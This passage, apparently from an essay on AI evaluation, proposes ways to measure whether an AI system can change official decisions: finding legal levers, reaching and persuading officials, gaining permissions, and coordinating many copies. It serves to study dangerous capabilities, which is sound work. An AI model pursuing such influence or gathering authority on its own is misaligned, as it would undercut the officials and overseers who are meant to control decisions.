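An evaluator who tested only whether an AI system can change a decision would learn little from most tests. If the true success rate is .006, 100 complete attempts have a 55% chance of producing no successes. The evaluator might then conclude that the system is harmless. They also would not know whether better reasoning, an introduction to the right official or a little delegated authority would change the result.

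Testing the four steps separately would be more informative. To test whether the system can find levers, evaluators could give it a real legal code and a goal, and have experts judge which of its proposed procedures would work. To test access, they could record what share of officials reply when nobody has introduced the system. If the true share were 10%, contacting 200 officials would estimate it to within about four percentage points. They could test persuasion by arranging meetings for the system, and test whether it can carry a change through by starting it with a supporter already in place. Multiplying the four results would give only a rough estimate of its overall chance of success, because the levers that a system finds most easily may be ones that few officials are willing to use.

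Evaluators should test agency separately by giving the system a broad goal and no reminders. They should record whether it starts to act, continues after a failure and chooses useful targets. The AI Village showed that counting actions is not enough.

Evaluators should report, with every result, the authority the system had at the start. A purchasing system that changes a firm's suppliers because it has permission to choose them is quite different from one that does so by persuading managers. Evaluators should also note any permissions the system gains during the test and who granted them. As with any measure of influence, they also need a comparison group, in this case people who decide without the system.

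Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to also compare AI systems working alone with people who have AI assistance. If the assisted people do at least as well over several months, a system acting alone would have less of an advantage over its opponents than a test against unaided humans suggests.

Finally, evaluators should measure how much repeated attempts depend on one another. They could have 50 copies of an AI system each approach a different office and another 50 all approach the same office, then compare how often at least one copy in each group succeeds. Six months later, after explaining to the officials how the earlier approaches worked, they could repeat the test and measure how much the success rate had fallen.
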